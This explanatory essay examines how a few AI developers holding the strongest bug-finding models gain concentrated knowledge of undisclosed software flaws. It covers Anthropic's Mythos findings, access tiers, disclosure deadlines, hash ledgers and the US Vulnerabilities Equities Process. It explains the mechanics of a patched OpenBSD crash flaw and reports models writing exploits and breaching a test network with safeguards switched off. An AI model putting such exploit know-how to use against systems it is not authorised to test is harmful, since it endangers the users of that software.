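# Concentrated knowledge of software vulnerabilities when few actors hold the strongest bug-finding AI

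## Undisclosed software flaws and the AI models that find them

A software vulnerability is a flaw in a program that lets someone make it do what its owner did not intend, such as crash, leak data or run an intruder's commands. Large programs contain many such flaws, and whoever learns of one first can tell the maker, keep quiet, sell the knowledge or use it. For decades, finding a serious flaw took rare skill and patience, and the people who could do it were scattered among engineers, hobbyists, criminals and spies. In 2026, AI models began to find thousands of serious flaws, and the companies with the strongest models gave access only to selected users. This meant a few organisations could learn of dangerous flaws in software that almost everyone depends on well before anyone else.

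### The life of a vulnerability

OpenBSD is a free operating system with a reputation for security, and it runs firewalls and other critical machines. In 1998 its programmers extended the code that handles internet connections and introduced a flaw that let attackers crash a machine remotely. An AI model from Anthropic found the flaw 27 years later, in early 2026.

At that point the flaw was a zero-day, a vulnerability unknown to the software's maker, so no patch exists. The finder may also have an exploit, which is working code or a procedure that uses the vulnerability. Anthropic's staff reported the flaw to OpenBSD's developers and kept the details private in the meantime. Security researchers call this coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the maker first and publishes after a patch or a fixed deadline. The deadline is commonly 90 days, according to *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and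 colleagues, 2026), a survey of what AI systems can do in this field. Once the maker knows, the flaw is no longer a zero-day, but it is still an undisclosed vulnerability, meaning one that somebody knows about and the public does not, whether or not anyone has told the maker.

On 25 March 2026, OpenBSD's developers published a patch that included a new check to make the system ignore malformed packets. The programmer Simon Willison later tracked it down and quoted the notice in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026). The patch is item 025 on the list of corrections for version 7.8, labelled a "reliability fix" and explained in one sentence. Many published flaws receive a CVE identifier, a number in the public catalogue Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, so that makers, administrators and scanning tools can refer to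 the same flaw without confusion. The notice he quotes has only OpenBSD's own number.

Once a patch is released, many users are slow to install it. Lbath and colleagues note that in large companies, a patch for the software on employees' machines can take more than six months to reach 90% of them. During that time, the patch also helps attackers, who can find the flaw by comparing the old code with the new.

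Many flaws never go through this sequence, and what happens to a flaw depends a good deal on who finds it. Makers search their own code, often with fuzzers, programs that feed software millions of random inputs and watch for crashes. The makers fix what they find, sometimes without saying what the update repaired. Independent researchers mostly report flaws to the maker, for credit or a cash reward, and publish afterwards. Brokers buy exploits and resell them, largely to governments, and an exploit loses most of its value once the maker learns of the flaw. Criminals use flaws for theft and extortion, or trade them. Intelligence agencies report some flaws and keep others for spying or sabotage. A set of flaws that a holder keeps for use is called a stockpile. The US government has a formal procedure for deciding whether to report a flaw or keep it, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process.

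Lbath and colleagues point out that coordinated disclosure assumes no one else is likely to find a flaw before the software's maker fixes it.

### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model, and said it did not plan to release the model to the public. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how the researchers used it to find software flaws. They put a program and its source code on an isolated machine and gave the model a prompt that amounted to "please find a security vulnerability in this program". The model read the code, guessed where a flaw might be, and ran the program to test the guess. If it found a flaw, it wrote a report with a demonstration exploit. Many copies worked in parallel, each starting from a different file, and the files most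 likely to contain flaws came first. A final copy then judged whether each report was real and worth attention.

The OpenBSD flaw found through this process is subtle. Computers on the internet number the bytes they send, and the receiver acknowledges what has arrived. Selective acknowledgement, an extension from 1996, lets the receiver list the separate ranges it has received, so the sender only has to resend the missing parts. OpenBSD keeps a list of "holes", which are ranges it has sent that the receiver has not yet acknowledged. When an acknowledgement arrives, OpenBSD shortens or deletes the holes it covers, and adds a new hole to the end of the list if the acknowledgement reveals a new gap further on. The code checked that the end of the acknowledged range was plausible but never checked the start.

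That omission is usually harmless, but the system crashes when a single acknowledgement both deletes the only hole on the list and calls for a new one, because it then tries to attach the new hole to the deleted entry. This requires the start of the range to be at or below the start of the hole and also above the highest byte acknowledged so far. Both conditions can hold only because the byte numbers are 32 bits long and wrap round. OpenBSD compared two of them, *a* and *b*, by computing *a* − *b* as a signed integer and checking whether the result was negative, which is reliable only while the two are within 2³¹ of each other. An attacker can make both comparisons come out true by setting the start about 2³¹ away from the real range.

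A thousand runs over OpenBSD cost under $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found this flaw cost less than $50, but no one could have known in advance which run would find it.

Earlier models could already find flaws but were poor at exploiting them. That changed abruptly with Mythos Preview. Carlini and colleagues asked for working exploits of vulnerabilities that Mozilla had already patched in its Firefox browser. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times, while Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's next-best model, succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview in the evening for a way to take over a machine remotely and had a complete exploit the next morning.

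Anthropic counted thousands of high- or critical-severity flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. On the day of the announcement, software makers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities the model had found. One company therefore held a very large set of undisclosed vulnerabilities in other people's software.

These numbers are the developer's own, and the severity count is partly an extrapolation. Outside contractors had reviewed 198 reports and agreed exactly with the model's rating in 89% of them. For some of the undisclosed flaws, Carlini and colleagues published cryptographic hashes, digital fingerprints that will later let outsiders confirm that Anthropic held a given document in April. Willison, who had no access to the model, remarked that calling a product too dangerous to release is a great way to build buzz. He still thought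 the caution was warranted, because he had found the OpenBSD patch and had read maintainers of Linux and of the download tool curl describe a flood of sound AI-written reports.

Anthropic held the model back because the same skill can be used for attack and defence, and the company did not yet have safeguards that could detect and block dangerous uses. Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to gain most in the long run, as they did from fuzzers, but warn that attackers could gain first if developers release such models carelessly. The restriction was meant to gain time, and in June Anthropic estimated that many other developers would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months.

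### Who got access

Access came through Project Glasswing, a programme that gives selected organisations restricted models for defensive work. A restricted model is a model, or a version of one with fewer safeguards, that only selected users can access. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names twelve launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA, Palo Alto Networks and Anthropic. Over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access to the model, to scan their own code and open-source code. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits.

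On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, whose first partners had by then found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the new partners as coming from a wider range of industries, including power, water, healthcare and communications. Each new partner had to meet security requirements. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

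The Free Press Journal listed India, Canada, Australia, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea among the new countries, but not China or Russia. It would have been surprising for a company controlled from either to be a member, because Anthropic had presented the programme from the start as a matter of security for "the US and its allies" and had named both countries as sources of state-sponsored attacks. Independent researchers were also left out at first. Open-source maintainers could apply through a separate scheme, but the launch offered freelance bug-hunters nothing comparable.

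### Restricted access in December 2026

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, to a small group of defenders. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that the public release came less than three months after Anthropic had judged no existing safeguards sufficient. The US government soon restricted both models on national security grounds and lifted the restrictions about three weeks later, according to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026).

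The current pair, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, works the same way. When Fable's safeguards flag a security question, they often pass it to a less capable model. Mythos is for vetted users, and since October there have been more ways to get vetted. Under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, individual researchers and bug-hunters can apply for the lowest of three tiers with a government photo ID and a description of their work, and the company aims to answer in two days. All three tiers include Mythos 5.2, with different safeguards. Glasswing members are moving to the highest tier.

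In April, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, offered its less restricted security model to users who passed identity checks, while Anthropic limited access to a short list of organisations. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted the two approaches at the time. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* describes how OpenAI split Daybreak, its programme for defenders, into two tiers in August.

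| Tier | Who can get it | Work it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether suspected flaws are real |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users, after a review with the US government | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |
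| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Vetted defenders | Finding flaws, reviewing code, checking patches |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Vetted defenders | More advanced defensive work, and offensive work |

In November, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, its strongest security model, to a select group within Daybreak Red and promised to extend access to the rest of that tier. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports that, in the company's tests, the model produced working exploits for 948 of 1,724 known Linux vulnerabilities, compared with 166 for an earlier model. It also found 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla classed as high severity.

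On 1 December, the UK government's AI Security Institute published evidence from outside the companies. Its researchers build simulated company networks and test whether models can break into them. In April, Mythos Preview had been the first to break into a small, weakly defended one. The new network, Zero Energy, had stronger controls and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in every completed run, without human help, according to the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, adds that the network took five months to build and that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run lasted 15.4 hours and cost $168.

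The conditions favoured the attacker. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) stresses that no security team was watching and that an error in the set-up gave the model a head start. The institute had also switched off the safeguards. This matters most here because anyone can pay to use GPT-6.2 Astra, but only OpenAI and those it approves can use it without the safeguards. In April, the restriction had kept outsiders from using a model at all. By December, the newest models were restricted largely through safeguards, which a developer can loosen for one customer and keep for another.

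Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, can also find software flaws. Lbath and colleagues found that within months these models matched earlier closed systems in how independently they find and confirm flaws. It is therefore uncertain how long the few actors with the strongest models will keep their lead. While they do, they can learn of dangerous flaws first and decide who else hears of them, when, and whether anyone fixes or exploits them. Does restricting the strongest models replace the danger of widespread misuse with concentrated power over the world's software, and if so, what could keep that power in check?

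## What a holder of vulnerability knowledge holds, and for how long

The phrase "a store of zero-days" covers four things that an organisation can hold separately: a list of unpatched flaws, working exploits for them, the ability to find more at will, and knowledge of which systems remain unpatched.

An entry on the list records where a flaw is and how to trigger it. The software's maker can start on a repair with that information, but an attacker also needs an exploit, which is harder to obtain. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) reports that the company's model GPT-5.5-Cyber flagged hundreds of possible security issues in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. For some of these issues, the model automatically produced working exploits, including 24 that let an ordinary user take full control of a machine and 8 that leak information about the kernel's memory.

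The ability to find more vulnerabilities depends on a strong model, computing power and people who can check the results. Claude Opus 4.6, an older Anthropic model, reported a serious memory flaw after twenty minutes when Anthropic had it examine Firefox's JavaScript engine. New code also keeps introducing new flaws. OpenAI's researchers found three flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine within days of their introduction.

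Knowing which systems are unpatched remains valuable after a flaw becomes public. In 2025, organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws that the US cybersecurity agency CISA lists as in use by attackers, and the median time to a full fix was 43 days, according to figures quoted in WWT's *Fifty-five days is a long time in cybersecurity*. Hosting companies and anyone who scans the internet can learn which organisations have yet to patch, with or without a strong AI model. Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, reports that OpenAI has outlined a possible future in which constant, internet-wide scanning would alert site owners or patch their systems directly. Whoever ran the scanning would know from day to day which systems were open to attack.

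### Deleting the list and keeping the model

Suppose a developer knows of a thousand unreported flaws and, under public pressure, deletes the list and the exploits but keeps the model. It has given up less than it seems, because it can search the same programs again, and for little money if Anthropic's runs over OpenBSD are a guide. The second search would probably miss some of the old flaws and find others, and people would have to check the results again, which is the slow part.

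The staff would also remember roughly what they had found, which may be enough to find the flaws again. Madhavapeddy (2026), in *Just a rumour of a bug is enough*, describes a flaw in cohttp, a web library for the programming language OCaml. After receiving a private report of the flaw, Madhavapeddy asked AI models to investigate how the affected code handled file paths. Claude Fable refused on security grounds, but DeepSeek V4 Pro, from a Chinese company, found several related flaws. Madhavapeddy's agent then wrote an exploit in under a minute. This is only one maintainer's experience. Madhavapeddy knew which code the model should examine, but so would staff who had deleted their list. Madhavapeddy also cites an older experiment in which an agent built on GPT-4 exploited 87% of 15 known flaws with their public descriptions and 7% without them.

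A holder who loses the model but keeps the list of flaws is in a weaker position, because the list loses value as makers patch the flaws and other people publish them. A rule that made developers count or destroy their stored flaws would therefore leave them much of their power unless it also covered how they use the model. Deletion leaves less for a thief to take, but it also means that nobody tells the makers, so the flaws stay in the software.

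### How large the store grows

A developer can intend to report everything and still hold a large store, because each flaw takes time to check, report and fix. In a steady state, the number held follows a simple rule, which queueing theorists call Little's law:

*flaws held = flaws confirmed per month × average months each stays undisclosed*

If 1,000 flaws are confirmed each month and wait three months on average, the developer holds 3,000 at any moment. The total stays the same as new flaws replace old ones. Shortening the average wait to one month reduces the total to 1,000. If a better model then triples the monthly inflow, the developer again holds 3,000 despite the shorter wait.

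A store of this sort is a by-product of the queue rather than a stockpile, but the knowledge in it is the same.

The rule assumes that flaws leave the store as fast as they enter, but so far they have left more slowly. Anthropic (2026) tracks its findings in open-source software on a public dashboard. The table compares the November counts with those that Anthropic (2026) gave in May.

| Findings in open-source software | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
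|---|---|---|
| Candidates, before any human check | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |

Between May and November, the firms confirmed about 800 flaws a month, while maintainers patched about 100. The comparison is rough because the May figures covered only Mythos Preview and the November figures include other Claude models, but that difference can't explain an eight-to-one gap.

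By November, about 4,450 reported findings had no patch that Anthropic knew of. Some will be false alarms, because 3,225 of the reports had gone straight to maintainers without outside review. About 4,100 more findings may not have reached maintainers at all, since only 1,862 of the 6,009 that the outside firms confirmed had been reported. The 4,100 is an upper limit, because the confirmed count includes duplicates and flaws that someone else had already reported. Anthropic acknowledges that many confirmed flaws are waiting because it and its partners lack the capacity to report them.

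About five months after Glasswing began, Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, examined the dashboard and complained in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) that under 10% of Anthropic's findings had reached a maintainer. That percentage makes the delay look worse than it was, since most of the findings were unchecked candidates. Other discrepancies are harder to dismiss. The dashboard's summary counted 421 patched flaws, but its detailed ledger showed 202. For 18 flaws, the patch had come out before Anthropic sent its report, so the company had been holding knowledge that was already out of date.

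Other programmes have similar backlogs. SC Media's *New coalition aims to streamline open source bug fixes* (2026) describes Athena, a group of two dozen companies that by June had processed over 20,000 findings and developed about 2,000 patches. *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026), by the security firm Trail of Bits, reports that OpenAI's programme for open-source software found hundreds of bugs in its first week. Trail of Bits engineers proposed 64 code changes and filed 51 issues that week, and many more findings were still in private disclosure.

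The wait for a fix can be much shorter when a developer finds the flaws in its own software. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a single Firefox release after it got Mythos Preview, according to the consultancy Luta Security. But most open-source projects have far fewer staff than Mozilla. In June, Anthropic described verifying, disclosing and patching flaws as the new bottleneck.

### Publishing at the deadline

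A fixed deadline for publishing a reported flaw limits how long the finder can keep it to itself. Once the finder publishes, users can at least switch off the affected software or protect it. But if there is no patch yet, attackers also learn of a flaw that users cannot repair.

Attackers now need very little time to act on a newly revealed flaw. Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026) reports that researchers at the security firm Dream saw an attacker build a working exploit nine hours after a critical flaw was disclosed. A proposed fix can also reveal a flaw. When Madhavapeddy publicly posted the proposed fix for cohttp for other programmers to review, probes for that type of flaw reached Madhavapeddy's website within about ten minutes.

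Google's bug-hunting team, Project Zero, now publishes flaws 90 days after reporting them to the software's maker, whether or not the maker has fixed them (Silvanovich 2026, *Policy and Disclosure*). It has decided to shorten this deadline to 60 days in February 2027 and to 30 in January 2028. It used to allow up to 30 extra days for users to install a patch, but it has dropped this because attackers can work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately.

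Project Zero consulted the makers that receive most of its reports before it set the schedule. They mainly worried that cutting the deadline immediately would give attackers unfixed flaws while makers were still learning to work faster. They also warned that programmers might fix flaws that had deadlines before worse flaws that didn't, and that some makers might stop trying to meet a deadline they considered impossible. Silvanovich still sees some short-term benefit in delay, but thinks it is shrinking because attackers are becoming more likely to find the flaw during the wait.

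### Anthropic's disclosure policy

On 16 November 2026, three days after Project Zero's announcement, Anthropic shortened its own disclosure deadlines. Its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) gives two reasons: models can now help write fixes, and others increasingly find the same flaws. The new deadlines apply only to reports sent on or after 1 January 2027.

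| Anthropic's deadlines | Reports before 2027 | Reports from 1 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Publication of critical and high-severity flaws | 90 days | 30 days |
| Publication of other flaws | 90 days | 45 days |
| Call in an outside coordinator if the maintainer is silent | 30 days | 15 days |
| Wait between a patch and full technical details | 45 days | 30 days |
| Flaws that attackers are already using | 7 days | 7 days |

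Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets out the company's disclosure procedure for open-source software and for closed-source software it has permission to test. A human researcher generally confirms a finding before Anthropic sends the maintainer a private report, with a candidate patch if it has one. If Anthropic has many findings for one project, it first tries to agree with the maintainer on a sustainable pace.

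The deadline runs from the report. If the maintainer does not answer within 15 days, Anthropic aims to bring in an outside coordinator that puts bug finders and software makers in touch. A maintainer who is making progress can ask for 14 more days. Otherwise Anthropic aims to share details publicly after 30 or 45 days, or once a patch is out if that comes sooner. After a patch, it generally holds back the full technical details for another 30 days so that users have time to install it.

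These are targets, and Anthropic keeps the right to depart from them for "a compelling security-related reason". It expects to agree on longer timelines for some flaws in critical infrastructure and for flaws that require a change to an internet standard. When it disagrees with a maintainer about severity, it generally accepts the maintainer's view, which could move many flaws from the 30-day limit to the 45-day one. According to Garrity, Claude rated 91.5% of findings as critical or high, while maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3% of the same findings. Project Zero ignores severity when it sets deadlines because it believes severity does not affect how likely attackers are to find a flaw.

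In November, Anthropic was still withholding serious flaws that it had reported to maintainers more than 90 days earlier, past its old limit. It gave the maintainers another 30 days, after which it will publish the reports on its dashboard under the updated policy. The new deadlines do not cover AI findings that no human has reviewed, such as those from OSS Scanner, Anthropic's free scanning service for open-source projects. Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, points out that Anthropic did not say which deadline applies to those findings.

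By Little's law, 800 confirmed flaws a month would mean a store of about 2,400 with a 90-day wait and about 800 with a 30-day wait. These figures assume that Anthropic reports each flaw as soon as someone confirms it. The new deadlines don't shorten the time a finding waits for review or for a slot in a maintainer's queue, and the dashboard suggests that much of the store is now at one of those two stages.

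Between May and November, Anthropic's total of reported findings grew by roughly 650 a month, while the number of patches grew by about 100 a month. If those rates continued, strict enforcement would also make hundreds of unpatched flaws public every month. The shorter deadlines make sense only if maintainers can fix flaws much faster than they did in 2026.

### OpenAI's reliance on maintainers

OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) sets no fixed deadline for publishing a flaw. The company usually publishes only with the maker's consent, but it can go ahead without consent if, for example, attackers are using the flaw or the maker is unlikely to act. Under the policy, a member of OpenAI's disclosure team also checks whether OpenAI uses the affected product. This is a sensible precaution, and it also gives OpenAI a small advantage from knowing about the flaw first.

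In October 2026 OpenAI proposed a fuller procedure for critical flaws in widely used software, based on a case that had just ended. In August the security firm Calif, which had access to OpenAI's models through Patch the Planet, found a critical flaw in PHP, a programming language used by a large share of the world's websites. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* announcement of 21 October, another firm, Wiz, independently found that flaw and a second one. A coalition of maintainers, researchers and security companies privately prepared fixes and defences for about two months.

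Zorz describes five stages in the resulting plan:

1. Maintainers, researchers and technical partners confirm the flaw and build a fix, which they then test by having AI models look for ways around it.
2. Affected organisations get a head start. A hosting company might test a temporary defence, for instance.
3. The group brings in governments.
4. Maintainers tell more distributors, service providers and operators.
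5. After the patch is out, the group publishes guidance and helps operators install it.

Three criteria determine who hears about a vulnerability early: how far an organisation can protect others, how much time it needs, and whether it can keep a secret. Maintainers make the final decision. Some participants might get only the signs of an attack to look for in their logs, while others might get a working exploit.

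Secrecy about the PHP flaws did not quite last. Krazit (2026) writes in *How the security community found the PHP flaws but stumbled* that the companies "almost pulled it off" but that the process broke down at the end. Many sites went offline as a precaution before companies around the world rushed to install the patches.

Letting maintainers decide when to publish a flaw has advantages over a fixed date, because they know their software and who depends on it, and they can hold back publication until users have a patch. But there is no limit on how long their consent can take, so there is no limit on the store of unpublished flaws either. The maintainers' control also begins only when someone tells them about the flaw, and until then OpenAI and its research partners decide who knows about it.

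### Proving later what a developer knew

Outsiders cannot inspect a private list of flaws, so Anthropic began publishing cryptographic hashes in April. A hash function turns a document of any length into a short string of characters called a digest. Changing a single comma gives a completely different digest. Nobody has a practical way to recover a detailed report from its digest, or to write a second document with the same digest.

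Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the company records each finding in a file with a fixed format. The file includes the project, the location of the flaw, the steps to reproduce it and a separate hash of the demonstration exploit. Anthropic hashes the file with a standard function, SHA-3-512, publishes the resulting digest in a ledger and keeps the file private.

After Anthropic sends the report, it adds the severity ratings and the date of discovery to the ledger. When the disclosure window closes, it names the project and releases the file. Anyone can then run the file through the function that produced the digest in the ledger. If the result matches, Anthropic must have had that exact file when it published the digest.

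A digest proves only that Anthropic had the finding by the date it published the digest. The ledger's "date committed" comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than that. Garrity noted that Anthropic had updated the ledger only twice by then, in bulk, so a digest might appear long after the discovery. An outsider who wants firm evidence of timing needs a dated copy of the ledger.

The ledger is also an incomplete record of what Anthropic knows. On 2 November it had 7,349 entries, including withdrawn and duplicate ones, compared with 37,966 candidates. It covers findings Anthropic has reported or plans to report, so a flaw a developer meant to keep for its own use would never have to appear there. Anthropic can also withdraw an entry before revealing the finding. The digest then stays in the ledger, marked as withdrawn, but outsiders never see the file, so they cannot tell what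 the flaw was.

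## How the US government decides to keep or disclose a flaw

The US government acknowledges that it keeps secret some of the software flaws it discovers, even though it also has to protect American software. Some National Security Agency (NSA) staff break into foreign systems to gather intelligence, while others protect the government's classified networks. During the Cold War these jobs seldom conflicted, because the Soviet military mostly used equipment that Americans did not. Today a foreign ministry and a hospital in Ohio may use the same brand of router. If the NSA tells the maker about a flaw, the patch protects the hospital but also stops the agency from using the flaw to spy on the ministry. If the agency says nothing, it can keep reading the ministry's messages, but anyone else who finds the flaw can attack the hospital.

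Other agencies have their own interests. The FBI, for example, uses flaws to search suspects' devices, while the Treasury worries about the security of banks. Officials call such an interest an "equity", which is why the process is named the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP).

### From a secret policy to a public charter

The process took effect in February 2010 under a classified policy, but for about three years most agencies did not follow it. Michael Daniel, President Obama's former cybersecurity coordinator, recalled that the NSA reviewed the flaws it found but its decisions did not reach the National Security Council, where the president's senior advisers coordinate security policy (Zetter, *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*).

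The public learned of the process because of Heartbleed, a flaw in the OpenSSL code that websites use to encrypt connections. Researchers revealed it in April 2014, about two years after it entered the code. Bloomberg News reported that the NSA had known about Heartbleed for at least two years and had used it to gather intelligence. The intelligence agencies denied this and, to support their denial, disclosed that the government had a formal process for such decisions, which favoured telling the software's maker. They did not mention that most agencies had ignored the process until recently. The National Security Council then publicly backed disclosure except where there was "a clear national security or law enforcement need", as *NSC backs disclosing software vulnerabilities* (2014) reports.

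Two weeks later, Daniel (2014) explained the policy in *Heartbleed* on the White House website. Disclosure usually makes sense because the economy and the military both depend on the internet, and a huge stockpile of undisclosed flaws would leave Americans unprotected. But a government that disclosed every flaw might miss intelligence that could stop a terrorist attack, or fail to discover worse flaws that its adversaries were already using.

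Daniel listed nine questions for any agency that wanted to keep a flaw. Four were about danger: how heavily important systems relied on the software, how serious the risk was, what an enemy could do with the flaw, and whether the government would notice if someone else used it. Three were about need: how badly the government wanted the intelligence, whether there was another way to get it, and whether using the flaw briefly would be enough. The last two were whether someone else was likely to find the flaw and whether anyone could fix it.

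Jack Goldsmith, a law professor and former Justice Department official, called the statement admirable in *Thoughts on White House Statement on Cyber Vulnerabilities* (2014), but thought it implied a weaker policy than the president's own review group had recommended. In December 2013, that group had advised keeping zero-days only rarely and briefly. A writer at Just Security, a law and policy site, was more sceptical, saying that after recent revelations about NSA hacking, the public might reasonably expect the agency to expose people to online threats rather than protect them.

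A lawsuit made the 2010 policy public in 2016. The following year, criminals and foreign states used stolen NSA tools, including the Windows exploit EternalBlue, in attacks around the world. The Trump administration published a new charter on 15 November 2017, amid what The Washington Times (2017) called growing concern about the government's hoarding of exploits. Rob Joyce, who then held Daniel's old job, defended keeping some flaws, arguing that they help the government pursue "extremely capable actors whose actions might otherwise go undiscovered and unchecked" (quoted in National Cryptologic Foundation, 2017).

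### The charter step by step

Under the White House's *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017), agencies should disclose a flaw unless the government has a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using it for intelligence, law enforcement or national security. A flaw qualifies for review if it is not publicly known and an agency found it after the original policy took effect in 2010. The process also covers flaws that contractors find for the government and some that foreign partners share with it. Weak device settings and designs that never included any security do not count as flaws.

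Ten departments and offices sit on the Equities Review Board, which meets monthly, or sooner if necessary:

- Defense, including the NSA and Cyber Command, the military's hacking force
- the Central Intelligence Agency
- the Office of the Director of National Intelligence
- Justice, including the FBI
- Homeland Security
- State
- Treasury
- Commerce
- Energy
- the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal spending

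An official at the National Security Council directs the process. As its secretariat, the NSA receives submissions, notifies the other agencies and keeps the records. It has the staff and secure systems for this, but it is also one of the agencies with the most to lose when the board discloses a flaw.

A decision goes through these steps:

1. The agency that learned of the flaw submits a description, a list of affected products and a recommendation to disclose or keep it.
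2. The secretariat notifies the other agencies within one business day.
3. Agencies with an interest have five business days to agree or object.
4. If one objects, experts from both sides meet within seven business days. They either reach agreement or send options to the board.
5. The board tries to reach consensus and otherwise takes a majority vote.
6. An agency that disagrees can contest the result, which sends the dispute up to the National Security Council.
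7. If the decision is to disclose, the submitting agency aims to tell the maker within seven business days. If it is to keep the flaw, the board reconsiders a year later.

The board reconsiders sooner if the government learns that criminals or foreign states are using the flaw. Zetter reports that members then have one business day to decide whether to disclose it.

The board can also choose an option between full disclosure and secrecy. It can limit how agencies use a flaw, or tell only selected organisations about it. It can also recommend a defence without describing the flaw, or inform the maker by "indirect means", a phrase the government has not explained.

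Agencies do not have to submit every flaw to the board. One exemption, which is harmless, covers flaws that their researchers or incident teams already plan to disclose quickly. A more troubling exemption covers flaws that come with a promise of secrecy. A broker who wants to sell the same exploit to several customers will insist on a nondisclosure agreement, since a patch would end the sales. An agency that signs the agreement can use the flaw without a review. Agreements with foreign governments can have the same effect. The agency must still report exempt flaws to the head of the board and tell the other members how many it has excluded.

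This exemption gives buyers and sellers a reason to prefer secret contracts. It also covers flaws that may be more dangerous than those the government finds itself, because a seller with several customers has already shared them with others. An agency may not learn how a purchased tool works. In 2016 the FBI paid an outside party to unlock the iPhone of one of the attackers in San Bernardino, California. It then said it could not submit the method for review because it had not bought the technical details.

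### A router flaw before the board

In a hypothetical case, an NSA analyst finds a flaw in the Halden R4, a fictional router with four million US users. The flaw lets anyone on the internet take control of the router without a password. The NSA wants to keep the flaw because a foreign company that sells missile parts uses the same model. The Departments of Homeland Security and Commerce object. The table applies the charter's main criteria to this case.

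| Criterion | Answer for the router | Favours |
|---|---|---|
| Use of the product | Homes, small firms and 2,000 clinics | Disclosing |
| Access an attacker needs | An internet connection | Disclosing |
| Chance that others find it | Moderate, since similar routers have had similar flaws | Disclosing |
| Chance that owners install a patch | Low, because most never update a router | Keeping |
| Intelligence value | High for the next few months | Keeping |
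| Other ways to get the intelligence | An informant, who is slower and less reliable | Keeping, weakly |
| Relations with industry | The maker is American and would be angry to learn of the delay | Disclosing |
| Relations with allies | Two allied countries use the router in hospitals | Disclosing |

The criterion about patches can weigh against disclosure when few owners would install the patch, because disclosure may at first help attackers more than users. But a board that always followed this reasoning would leave the worst-maintained devices unsafe indefinitely. It would be better to ask whether the maker could install the update automatically, or whether internet providers could block attacks in the meantime.

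The board might let the NSA use the flaw against the missile supplier for three months and then tell the maker, or it could vote to disclose at once. The charter gives the criteria no weights, so two careful boards could agree on every answer in the table and still decide differently.

Even when the government decides to disclose a flaw and meets every deadline, nearly two months could pass before it tells the maker. The notice, responses and talks can take 13 business days, the next monthly meeting may be another four weeks away, and the agency then has seven business days to contact the maker.

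### Choosing when to disclose

Caulfield, Ioannidis and Pym (2017), in *The U.S. Vulnerabilities Equities Process*, argue that the government is choosing when, rather than whether, to disclose a flaw, because even a flaw it keeps can become public later. Their economic model combines Daniel's questions to find the best date for disclosure.

A much simpler version shows the idea. The government should keep a flaw for another month only while

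*value of another month's use > chance that someone else starts using it that month × harm they would do*

Suppose the router flaw is worth 10 units of intelligence in the first month and 20% less each month after that, as the missile company replaces equipment and the NSA learns what it wanted to know. Misuse by someone else would do 100 units of harm. If the chance of this is 2% a month, the expected harm from waiting is 2 units a month, and the flaw's monthly value falls below that after about seven months. At 6% a month, the government should disclose after about two months. At 10%, it should tell the maker immediately.

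The decision depends heavily on how likely others are to find the flaw. Intelligence officials have long defended some secrecy with the doctrine of "nobody but us", which holds that an agency may keep a flaw if no adversary is likely to find or use it. In the example, an agency that estimates the risk at 2% when it is 10% keeps the flaw seven months too long.

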